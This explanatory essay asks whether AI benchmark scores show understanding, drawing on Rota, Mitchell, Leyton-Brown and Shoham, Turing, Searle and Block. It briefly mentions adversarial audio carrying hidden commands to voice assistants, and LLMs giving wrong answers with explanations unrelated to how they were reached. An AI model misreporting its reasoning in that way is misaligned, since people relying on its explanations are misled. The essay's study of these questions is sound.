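# Does Benchmark Performance Show That AI Systems Understand? The Barrier-of-Meaning Debate

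## Rota's question and Mitchell's argument

The "barrier of meaning" is a supposed gap between processing inputs successfully and grasping what they mean, as people do. The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota named it in a short 1986 essay on artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the phrase in 2018, arguing that none of the AI programs of the time understood what it was doing, even though they could beat grandmasters at chess and Go, recognise faces and translate between hundreds of languages. Much of the dispute since then concerns evidence. Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and by 2026 the systems match or beat people on many of them. Some researchers take such scores as a sign of understanding, while others think they show only that the systems are good at the tests. The answer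 matters for judging how far people can trust a system outside the tests and how soon to expect human-level AI, meaning AI that can do what people do across most tasks.

### Ulam's dictionary game

Rota wrote his essay in memory of Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Rota's memoir of Ulam (1987) traces the Monte Carlo method, which calculates by random sampling, to Ulam's exchanges with John von Neumann. In the essay, as Monti (2023) recounts in *The Unmeaning Machine*, Rota recalls a conversation with Ulam on a walk in Santa Fe. AI was booming, and the two wondered whether a machine could ever grasp the meaning of words.

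*The Barrier of Meaning* (Durusau, 2014) reproduces a passage in which Ulam proposes the game of writing a dictionary of common words, with definitions explicit enough to program. For "key", Ulam takes a key out of his pocket and asks Rota to look at it. He says that nobody can tell it is a key by staring at it unless they already have some familiarity with how people use keys. Then he points to a man going by in a car. Rota sees a passenger, though nothing in the man's appearance makes him one, and he would look the same after getting out. Anyone who tries to write these definitions ends up describing "not an object, but a function, a role", and the role depends on a context, without which the meaning is lost.

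Ulam then argues that people who perceive intelligently always perceive functions, whereas a camera only registers objects. He criticizes Rota for picturing the brain as a registering device and says AI researchers were making the same mistake. They had begun to talk about context, but they still wanted to build machines that see by imitating cameras, "perhaps with some feedback thrown in". Ulam expected this to fail because it started from a logical misunderstanding.

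The two men had played a version of the game before. In January 1974 Françoise Ulam listened to them plan a dictionary that would define everyday words in mathematical terms, and her transcript appears in Ulam (1987), in *Conversations*. They spent most of the session on "but". Rota's best attempt used two sets and one element. The speaker expects the element to belong to the first set, but it turns out to belong to the second. Ulam added that the two sets must be close in some way, since nobody would say that a pencil is long but black. The definition still relies on the speaker's expectation, which a programmer would have to supply.

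Ulam also wanted to define "key". In 1974 he looked for its meaning in topology and combinatorics. He described a key as something that has to enter the lock in a certain way, which is hard to find at random, and then perform a sequence of operations. In the 1986 essay, the same word illustrates what no physical description can capture. It is hard to tell how much of that shift was Ulam's and how much was Rota's, since the essay is Rota's retelling. The shift suited Rota, who listed the essay among his critiques of reductionism, the idea that the mind is nothing more than the brain or that biology is a branch of physics. He did so in the introduction to the book that reprints the essay, excerpted in Cut the Knot's *Indiscrete Thoughts*.

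Rota's best-remembered sentence, as the Santa Fe Institute quotes it, is "I wonder whether or when artificial intelligence will ever crash the barrier of meaning." The question is still open, and "whether or when" seems the right wording. Ulam's argument counts against understanding in a machine that sorts what it registers without any grasp of what those things are for, but it doesn't rule out a machine that learns the use of keys in some other way.

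### How the systems learn

Mitchell's argument concerns systems that learn from examples. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called its weight. Engineers train the network on examples instead of writing rules for telling a cat from a dog. They feed it an example, compare its output with the right answer, and let an algorithm adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a very large collection of examples, called the training data. ("Deep learning" is the same procedure with many layers of units.) The final weights are whatever values gave low error on those examples. Nobody chose them, and they may depend on features of the data that no person would think relevant.

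An input is in distribution if it is the same kind as the training data, and out of distribution otherwise. If a network learned to spot pedestrians from daylight photographs, a daylight photograph of a new street is in distribution, but a photograph of that street at night is not. Benchmark designers often draw test items from the same sources as the training data, so a network can score very well and still fail on inputs that a person would consider similar.

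A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to assign probabilities to what might come next in a text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is an LLM that has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Neither term appears in Mitchell's article. Each program in her examples did one job, such as transcribing speech, whereas people now use the same LLM for almost anything they can express in text.

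LLMs also make Ulam's point harder to apply. He objected that a machine shown a key has no familiarity with how people use keys. A model trained only on text has never been shown a key, yet its training data contain a vast number of sentences in which people lose keys, copy them and leave them under doormats. Ulam and Rota had no occasion to ask whether this counts as familiarity with how people use keys. This question is central to the section on whether words can have meaning without contact with the world.

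### Mitchell's argument in five steps

Mitchell, who worked at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, made her case in the *New York Times* on 5 November 2018, a few weeks after she had led a workshop on the same theme. A journal reprinted the piece the following February, as Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*. She was writing for newspaper readers and did not number her premises, but they come out roughly like this:

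1. AI systems that match or beat people on a task fail when the input changes in ways that would not trouble a person.
2. Anything that understood the input as people do would not fail in that way.
3. So these systems lack humanlike understanding.
4. Intelligence that is both general and reliable requires such understanding.
5. So forecasts of imminent human-level AI will fail.

Her evidence for the first step begins with two small errors. She dictated "The bareheaded man needed a hat" to her phone, which transcribed it as "The bear headed man needed a hat." Google Translate turned "I put the pig in the pen" into French with the word *stylo*, a pen for writing. In both cases the raw input fits either reading. A listener picks the right one by knowing that a person without a hat may need one, and a translator by knowing that a pig does not fit inside a writing pen. The word "pen" in the second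 example could have been an entry in Ulam's dictionary, since what makes something a pigpen is how farmers use it.

Mitchell then cites research in which programs that answer questions about a document made errors when experimenters added a short, irrelevant snippet. Vision and game-playing programs failed after similarly small changes to a picture or a screen. She also cites adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause errors a person would not make. One is an audio clip that sounds like background music to people but carries a hidden command to a voice assistant.

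Adversarial examples are more alarming than the pig and hat examples for anyone who has to secure a system, but they need some care as evidence about understanding. An attacker searches through many possible changes for one that works, and nobody can run the same search on a human brain. The pig and hat examples don't have this problem because Mitchell was simply using the products.

All of these examples are at least eight years old and may not describe current AI. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Scores also rose on ARC, a set of visual puzzles from 2019 in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The LLMs of 2020 solved almost none of them, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved more than three quarters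 at the end of 2024, and later models have scored higher. The first step is therefore checked against current systems in the sections on language and reasoning benchmarks and on vision and game-playing. High scores alone cannot refute it, because Mitchell granted in 2018 that game-playing programs were "superhuman" and her complaint was about what happened when someone changed the game.

### From errors to a lack of understanding

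The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Mitchell never quite asserts. She writes that the failures "underscore" the programs' lack of understanding, and later that this lack leaves them open to unexpected errors. This argument is weaker than the numbered one, but probably better. It infers a likely cause, since the failures need an explanation and a lack of understanding would provide one.

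An obvious objection is that people who understand something also make mistakes. A tired listener mishears "bareheaded", and a student who knows algebra drops a minus sign. Nobody concludes that the student doesn't understand algebra, because a person can have an ability and still fail to show it on a given occasion. Mitchell answers that the programs are unreliable in "decidedly unhuman-like ways", so the kind of error matters more than the number. People do not, for example, lose the ability to play a game when the background changes colour.

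That answer seems fair, but it most directly shows that the programs work differently from people. It shows that they lack understanding only if the definition of understanding includes working the way people do. Mitchell openly uses such a definition, since she denies that the programs have *humanlike* understanding. The section on what "understanding" means covers whether that is the right standard.

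Mitchell's argument treats failures as evidence that a system lacks understanding, but the absence of failures would not show that it understands. If developers removed every failure on her list, she would lose her evidence, but the systems might be passing for other reasons, such as training data that had grown to cover the cases they used to get wrong. Someone who thinks understanding is nothing more than the right behaviour will reject this last point, and the section on whether behaviour alone can prove understanding discusses that disagreement. Researchers can also address the third step directly by looking inside a network for structures that would amount to understanding or substitute for it. The section on what they have found inside the models covers this work.

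### From a lack of understanding to failed forecasts

Mitchell's fourth step links understanding to reliability. She has to restrict it to *general* intelligence, because she accepts that chess programs beat grandmasters without understanding chess, and those programs are reliable at chess. She thinks the open world keeps producing situations that systems weren't trained for, and that only a system with understanding can cope with them. Two years later, in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2020) writes more cautiously that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the limits on how general and reliable AI systems are. This makes the premise a hypothesis that experiments could support or undermine. The sections on common sense and on abstraction and analogy examine part of it, namely whether systems have the abilities that Mitchell thinks generality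 depends on.

The conclusion about forecasts does not follow from the earlier steps alone. Systems that lacked something in 2018 could have it by 2028, so the argument also needs the premise that they are unlikely to acquire it in between. Mitchell supplies this premise in two parts. She holds that deeper networks and larger datasets are not likely to be enough on their own, and that decades of work on giving machines common sense had produced little progress. This premise looks to me like the part of the argument most open to challenge, because it is a prediction about a method, and the industry has since spent enormous sums trying that method.

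Mitchell also has a separate reason for doubt: she had watched similar predictions fail. The slides for her lecture *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning* include Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. A record like that is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it would count equally against every forecast, including one that turned out to be right. The section on forecasts of human-level AI compares the predictions with what happened.

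### Mitchell's remedy

Mitchell wants AI researchers to study human cognition to get past the barrier. She argues that people understand situations by drawing on broad intuitive knowledge of how the physical world works and of what other living creatures want and are likely to do. People can also generalise, form abstract concepts and draw analogies, which lets them adapt concepts to new cases. She thinks the field should step back from "ever bigger networks and more massive data collections" and return to its origins as an interdisciplinary science of intelligence. The section on proposals to learn from human cognition covers the results of such attempts.

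Mitchell's practical worry was that people would trust AI systems with too much autonomy without knowing where they fail. Companies were under pressure to sell systems that worked well enough on narrow tasks. She imagines an airport security system that keeps a traveller off a flight because it confuses the traveller's face with a criminal's, and a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian in unusual light. A system that fails without warning on slightly unusual inputs is dangerous in these settings, regardless of what one thinks meaning is or whether the system understands it.

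## What "understanding" means

Mitchell claims that AI systems lack *humanlike* understanding. Two people who agree about everything a system does can still disagree about this claim if they mean different things by "understanding". Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot why people with chronic kidney disease so often become anaemic, meaning that they have too few red blood cells. The chatbot correctly replies that healthy kidneys release a hormone, erythropoietin, which makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells, and that damaged kidneys release too little of it. Researchers disagree about what else would have to be true for the chatbot to count as understanding kidney disease.

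### The Santa Fe workshop

In October 2018, thirty researchers from AI, psychology, animal behaviour, philosophy and other fields spent three days on this problem at a Santa Fe Institute workshop. They shared the intuition that AI systems lacked humanlike understanding but, as Mitchell reports, declined to define the term "understanding". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called such mental terms "suitcase words" because people pack so many meanings into them. Someone who says that a nurse understands kidney disease may mean that she can explain it, knows what to do when a patient's potassium rises, or knows what patients go through.

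The participants listed "correlates" instead, meaning features that go along with understanding in people and other living things. The main ones are easy to apply to the chatbot:

- Core knowledge is the sense of objects, causes and other minds that infants have at birth or develop soon after. The chatbot would need it to see that a kidney stops cleaning the blood once a surgeon has taken it out.
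- Abstraction means forming general concepts and carrying them over to new situations by analogy. With it, the chatbot could reason about a kidney disease that its training data never mentioned.
- Active perception means seeking out information. The chatbot would ask which medicines the patient takes before it explained her symptoms.
- Causal models represent what brings about what. The chatbot could use one to predict that injections of erythropoietin will raise the number of red blood cells.
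- Metacognition is a model of one's own thinking. It would let the chatbot notice that it doesn't know enough about a rare inherited condition.
- Embodiment means having a body that acts in the world, which the chatbot lacks. Whether understanding requires one is controversial.

One participant proposed a test that combines several of these. A machine that understands "jump" should jump when asked, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently near people.

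These features occur together in people, but a chatbot can have some without others, and the list contains no rule for how many are enough. One participant doubted that understanding is a single thing, and wanted those who believe in one general process to demonstrate it with data on human cognition and the brain. Minsky complained in 1980 that terms such as "believe" and "know" are "technically too coarse to support powerful theories". Mitchell points out that ill-defined concepts, such as "gene" and "force", are often central to a science. That is a good reason to keep studying understanding. But a doctor learns little from the claim that a system understands kidney disease unless the speaker adds which of these features the system has.

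### Grasping how facts hang together

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes several things that people can understand. Understanding a sentence takes competence with words. A person can also understand why something is so, such as why a patient is anaemic, or understand a whole subject, such as kidney disease. The chatbot could interpret the patient's question correctly without understanding why kidney patients become anaemic, or have the right account of anaemia but understand little else about kidney disease. Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that neither understanding why nor understanding a subject reduces to the other.

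Both seem to require more than a collection of facts. A student who memorises a textbook may know a lot without understanding much of it. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks the student lacks a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Catherine Elgin stresses that this grasp lets people draw new inferences and handle new cases, as a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. For Stephen Grimm, a person who grasps how a system works can anticipate whether and how a change in one part would affect the others. On Grimm's account, the chatbot should be able to work out that erythropoietin injections will ease a patient's anaemia but won't restore her kidneys' ability to filter blood.

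"Grasping" is still a metaphor, and Alison Hills replaces it with six abilities. Someone who understands why a patient is anaemic can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can infer from the hormone shortage that the patient is probably anaemic, and from the anaemia she can name the shortage as the reason. The last two abilities are to make the same two kinds of inference in a related case, such as a kidney tumour that releases too much erythropoietin. She should expect a patient with such a tumour to have too many red blood cells and, if she learns about the blood cells first, suspect an excess of the hormone.

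Hills's list is the easiest of these accounts to turn into a test. A chatbot that had only stored a sentence about anaemia could repeat it but would fail the question about the tumour. But the tester has to choose the related case carefully, because an LLM's training data probably covers the tumours too.

Philosophers disagree about how much error is compatible with understanding. Kvanvig allows false beliefs about minor points of a subject but not about central ones. Elgin finds this too strict. She argues that a schoolchild who believes people descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, and that Copernicus improved on Ptolemy's understanding of the planets even though he gave the Earth a circular orbit. If the chatbot describes the kidney as a sieve, the description isn't strictly true, because the kidney takes back most of the water it filters out, but it helps patients follow what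 has gone wrong. Elgin could credit the chatbot with some understanding. Kvanvig would first have to decide whether the sieve description is central to the subject, and philosophers have no agreed way of deciding that.

Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that it is. Kvanvig disagrees, and imagines a dyslexic man who reads an error-filled history of the Comanche and happens to misread every error as a truth. The man is right only by accident, so he lacks knowledge, but Kvanvig thinks he could still understand the history. Critics find it implausible that anyone could come to understand the world by luck. The same problem arises for an LLM, which learns about kidneys from textbooks and from web pages of varying quality. If it ended up with the right account of anaemia by luck, Kvanvig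 could grant that it understands and Grimm could not, although a patient would get the same answer either way.

### Compressed causal concepts

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, come closer to a definition than the workshop did. They admit that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition, but they tie it to concepts, meaning mental models of things, situations, events and oneself that include knowledge of causes. People use these models to predict, generalise, reason about what would have happened otherwise and explain themselves to others.

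The best models are also highly compressed. Mitchell and Krakauer compare the growth of human understanding to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy described the motions of the planets with circles moving on other circles. Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton then explained the ellipses by gravity. Newton's account was concise and causal. A kidney researcher could start with a huge table that links laboratory results to what later happened to patients. The table might predict very well for patients like those in it. The causal account is much shorter, and a doctor can use it to work out the effect of a treatment that no patient in the table received.

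On this definition the chatbot's correct answer about anaemia settles very little, because it could come from a causal model or from a vast store of correlations between words. Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the debate over LLMs to three questions:

1. Is it a category error to speak of understanding here at all, because LLMs only associate words with other words and never with physical, social or mental experience?
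2. Do LLMs form something like human concepts despite their lack of physical experience, and do larger models form better ones?
3. If LLMs don't form such concepts, can statistical correlations on an enormous scale still give them abilities equivalent to human understanding, or even abilities that people cannot have?

Mitchell and Krakauer take the last possibility seriously. They ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if they gave a system such abilities, or whether this would be a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Their examples are AlphaZero, which plays chess at a superhuman level, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A medical equivalent would be a system that was better than any specialist at predicting which patients will lose kidney function, although nobody could find a causal model in it.

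Calling this understanding can mislead people who don't know the system's limits. If they hear that a system understands kidney disease, they will expect it to cope when something changes, because a person who understands the disease usually would. But correlations from past patients may stop holding once doctors adopt a new drug. Doctors can check whether the system's predictions remain accurate after the change, and the result would be more useful to them than deciding whether to use the word "understanding".

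### Satisfactory answers over a scope of questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, offer a definition that leaves out concepts and grasping altogether. They observe that nobody simply understands. A person understands arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. They call the subject matter the scope, and define it by a set of questions together with a probability for each question, so that common or important questions can count for more. A scoring rule gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1, and they call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

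- Its average score is at least the passing grade, for example 0.7.
- The probability that it gives a ridiculous answer to a random question is at most some tiny threshold, for example 0.001.

The kidney chatbot could therefore still understand even if it made ordinary mistakes, such as suggesting a slightly outdated treatment, which might lose it half a mark. But it must almost never make an error like recommending potassium supplements to a patient whose potassium is already dangerously high. Answering "I don't know" can score very low on a basic question, but high on one that researchers can't answer either.

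Testers cannot ask every question in a large scope, so they have to sample. In the simplest case, they look for one kind of error and the chatbot makes none. If the chatbot got 1% of all the questions in the scope wrong, its chance of answering 299 random questions without an error would be 0.99^299, or about 4.95%. A chatbot with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass such a test at most one time in twenty, so a tester who sees 299 correct answers and no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For *n* correct answers and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). To allow for one error and still show that the rate is below 1%, the tester would have to plan for 473 questions.

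A 1% limit on ridiculous answers is far too loose. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest about 0.05%, low enough that a system would usually answer a hundred questions without a ridiculous answer. Confirming this at 95% confidence takes nearly 6,000 questions with no ridiculous answers. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using 1,000 questions to measure the average score and 10,000 to test for ridiculous answers. If an expert is paid $10 to mark each answer, 10,000 questions would cost $100,000, and the developer would have to pay again after retraining the system.

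Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose using explanations to reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the chatbot states the formula by which it estimates kidney function from a blood test. If it really does always use that formula, the tester can give it credit for every question the formula covers. If the formula covers half of the scope, the tester needs only about half as many questions to check for ridiculous answers. The first condition is important because an LLM can produce an explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reproduce a ChatGPT session from November 2023 with wrong answers and bogus explanations for them.

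The sampling result also holds only for questions drawn from the same source in the same way. If the 299 questions came from a bank of medical exam questions, the result covers the rest of the bank, but not patients who type half a sentence on a phone and leave out an important symptom. Leyton-Brown and Shoham want every scope to include natural rephrasings, but people writing a scope leave out what seems too obvious to ask. For example, nobody would think to test whether the chatbot knows how many kidneys are left after a surgeon removes one of two. Leyton-Brown and Shoham are unsure how serious this problem is, because a system without such background knowledge should eventually fail on harder questions too. Many of Mitchell's examples from 2018 involve knowledge that seems too obvious to test.

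In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that LLMs understood very narrow scopes, such as the capital cities of countries, but no demanding ones. That verdict was about the models of the time, but anyone can apply their definition to a newer system by running the same test. The definition also implies that what happens inside a chatbot matters only through its answers, a view that many people reject. Leyton-Brown and Shoham openly accept this implication, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept.

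### Understanding and consciousness

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, use a thought experiment to find out what people mean by "understanding". They imagine a chatbot, Z, that does better than people on every possible test, including tests nobody has invented yet, but seemingly has no subjective experience, and they ask whether Z understands. Z is a chatbot version of the philosophical "zombie", a being that behaves just like a person but feels nothing.

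People who answer yes have what Goldstein and Stanovsky call a functional definition, on which a system understands a task if it does the task at least as well as a human expert. By that definition, chess programs understand chess. Mitchell denies that they do, although she and a functionalist would agree about every move the programs make. People who answer no have a "conscious" definition, which also requires that there be something it is like to be the system. Goldstein and Stanovsky read John Searle's Chinese room argument as relying on this definition. A chatbot that answered questions about kidneys as well as a specialist would meet the functional definition, but no set of questions about kidneys could show that it met the conscious one.

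A critic might say that whether Z understands depends on how it works, not on whether it is conscious, and that Z wouldn't understand if it only looked up stored answers. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z couldn't work this way. Its memory is finite and people can form infinitely many meaningful texts, so it would fail somewhere if it relied on storage. This reply depends on their stipulation that Z passes every possible test, so it doesn't apply to a real chatbot, which has passed only a finite number of tests and may well have stored some of the answers.

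Consciousness is not sufficient for understanding. The patient who asked about her anaemia is conscious, and she asked because she didn't understand it. Whether consciousness is necessary is harder to say. The "aha" feeling that often comes with understanding is a weak reason to think it is. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and psychologists have found that people often think they understand how a bicycle or a helicopter works when they don't. So the chatbot's presumed lack of an "aha" and a user's strong impression that it understood her are both weak evidence about whether it understands.

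In ordinary use, intelligence is a general capacity, whereas understanding is always of something in particular. A brilliant physicist who has never read about kidneys doesn't understand kidney disease, and on Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, a system could understand kidney disease and be useless at everything else. Defining intelligence as understanding, or the reverse, would make Mitchell's premise that general intelligence requires understanding true by definition.

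### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

If two people expect the same results from every test of the chatbot and every examination of its internals, but still disagree about whether it understands, their dispute is about words. The disagreement over Z was designed to be of this kind. The one over the lucky reader of Comanche history comes close, since both sides agree about what he believes and how he came to believe it.

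Other cases are harder to sort. A 2022 survey, which Mitchell and Krakauer cite, asked researchers in language processing whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Respondents had to decide for themselves what would count as non-trivial, so some of those who disagreed may have expected exactly the same abilities from future models as those who agreed.

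Queloz and Beckmann argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) that the question is about more than how to use the word "understand". They imagine a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a puzzling case. The model may have reached a high benchmark score through shortcuts that fail on unusual patients, so she can't rely on the score alone. Even if she avoids the word "understand", she still has to ask whether the model's answer depends on what causes the disease. She also needs to know whether the model handles new cases, whether its diagnosis is consistent with its answers about complications and treatment, and whether it has learned an underlying rule or only stored examples. Philosophers have proposed each of these as the mark of understanding, and the doctor needs the answers whichever philosopher is right.

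Some of the answers depend on how a model gets from question to reply. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. They prompted it to name one other symptom to ask about, and its leading answer was visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The model could have linked the words of the case directly to the words of the answer, or identified the disease first. The researchers traced the computation and found that it used an internal representation of preeclampsia. When they suppressed this representation, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

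This was a single case, so at most it supports trusting the model in similar cases. But it answered a factual question, and people who define understanding differently can accept the result, whether they think understanding requires consciousness or care only about the answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) goes further and sorts such internal structures into three tiers of understanding.

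Part of the disagreement is about responsibility. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, accepts that understanding language is partly an inner process, in which a person builds a model of the situation a sentence describes, but treats it as a social commitment too. When a doctor tells a patient that she has understood the symptoms, the patient can ask for her reasons and hold her responsible if they turn out to be bad. Schlangen doubts that a machine can make such a commitment without people behind it, and suggests that LLMs may be able to *model* language understanding without understanding language. No test of the kidney chatbot can settle this, because the hospital can change who takes responsibility for its answers without changing the chatbot.

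## Whether behaviour alone can prove understanding

Suppose the kidney chatbot gets a very high score on the exam that kidney specialists sit. A doctor might think the score guarantees that the chatbot understands kidney disease, or only that it makes understanding more likely. If we can conceive of even one system that scores as well without understanding, the score is not a guarantee. It can still be good evidence, just as a pregnancy test is good evidence even though it is sometimes wrong. The famous thought experiments are mostly about the guarantee, but people who cite benchmark scores usually need only the weaker claim.

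### Turing's test

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to running an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what people now call the Turing test, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

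Turing did not define thinking as success in the imitation game. He called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion, and he allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would lose. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, although people often treat it as a pass mark for thought.

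Turing thought that success should count for something, as his answer to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson shows. Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and could "know that it had written it", a phrase Goldstein and Stanovsky quote. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people get round the problem with a polite convention that everyone does. He then imagined an oral exam for a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that examiners already used such questions to find out whether a student had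 understood something or learned it parrot-fashion.

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that when Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, he also decided what kind of evidence would count, and that this decision has constrained AI research for seventy years. This seems a fair description of how the field came to rely on scores. But Turing's examiner chose each question based on the last answer, whereas most benchmarks use the same questions for every system, so a benchmark score is weaker evidence than the kind Turing had in mind.

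Machines can now win the imitation game. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and 36% of the time when it had no character to play. The model was the same in both conditions, so the extra 37 points seem to reflect how well it acted the part.

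Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist, thinks that LLMs may not be intelligent but that Turing was still right, because what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people believe an LLM is intelligent. This may be true if the aim is to predict how people will treat LLMs. The view is less helpful to a patient who believes a chatbot understands her illness and follows its bad advice.

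### Searle's Chinese Room

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle argued against the claim that the right behaviour guarantees understanding. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, although that detail wasn't in the story. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

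Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters. The rulebook lets him match the characters by their shapes and tells him which ones to pass back. The people outside call the sheets questions and answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, whoever ran it would understand Chinese.
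2. Searle runs the program by following the rulebook.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle later explained his conclusion by arguing that a program handles symbols only by their form, that understanding requires their meaning, and that form is not enough to produce meaning. He was disputing the claim that a program could be sufficient for understanding, whatever the behaviour. But the room's answers match a native speaker's, so if nothing in the room understands Chinese, perfect answers don't guarantee understanding either.

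Defenders of the systems reply, one of several that Searle discusses, say that Searle in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. On this view, the third premise is true but irrelevant. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and would still not know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say that his head would now contain a second system that does understand Chinese, although the English-speaking Searle has no access to it. Searle found this absurd. The idea is certainly strange, but I wouldn't put much weight on anyone's intuitions about a case as strange as a man who has memorised a rulebook for an entire language.

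The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to hamburgers as well as to other symbols. Searle thought this conceded his main point, since it adds something to the program. He also denied that the addition would help. He argued that if he sat in the robot's head and some of the characters came from its camera, he would follow the same rules without knowing that the camera was pointed at a hamburger. The section on whether words can have meaning without contact with the world covers the case for the robot reply.

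Supporters of the brain-simulator reply imagine a program that copies every nerve-cell firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They argue that if she understands Chinese, the copy must too. Searle responded by replacing the rulebook with water pipes, in which each valve stands for a connection between nerve cells. If he opened and closed the valves as the program directs, he argued, neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But no single cell in the woman's brain understands Chinese either, and she does. Searle answered that brains have causal powers that a simulation lacks, just as a simulated storm doesn't leave anyone wet. A simulated calculation, however, is a real calculation. The thought experiment does not settle the central disagreement, which is whether simulating understanding produces the real thing, as it does with calculation, or fails to, as it does with a storm.

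The argument applies to LLMs as much as to Schank's programs. Nobody wrote an LLM's weights as rules, but a clerk could still do the arithmetic by hand. For a model with a hundred billion weights, each word or piece of a word would take roughly two hundred billion additions and multiplications, or more than 6,000 years at one per second. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright says that trained models contain a representation of the meaning of words, although developers only had them predict "gibberish symbols". Searle could reply that the clerk would write out every number in that representation without learning any Chinese. A defender of the systems reply would say that the clerk was never supposed to understand Chinese, and that the representation is where one should expect to find the understanding.

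### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives a simpler counterexample. Programmers write out in advance every sensible typed conversation that would fit within a set time, and a machine stores them all. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass any test of that length, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

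This example avoids most of the dispute about the Chinese room. It has no man inside whose understanding we could misjudge, and few people want to say that the "whole system" understands when the system is a list.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. If the judge can choose among a million messages at each turn and the conversation lasts twenty turns, the table needs a reply for each of 1,000,000^20 sequences of messages, which is 10^120 entries. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10^40 entries. A real judge would have far more than a million messages to choose from, since a vocabulary of a thousand words already gives a million two-word messages. Goldstein and Stanovsky's point that Z has a finite memory, from the section on what "understanding" means, is a version of this objection.

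The reply is correct about the physics, but it gives up the strict form of the guarantee. Anyone who relies on it accepts that a table would not understand even if it existed, and therefore that how a system produces its answers matters. They can still claim that, in a universe of this size, only a system that understands could produce those answers. But that is a claim about which mechanisms are possible, and it treats behaviour as evidence for one mechanism over another. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) takes this step explicitly. It contrasts "understanding-as-reliability", which a big enough table would have, with a view on which a listener understands if a message produces an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended.

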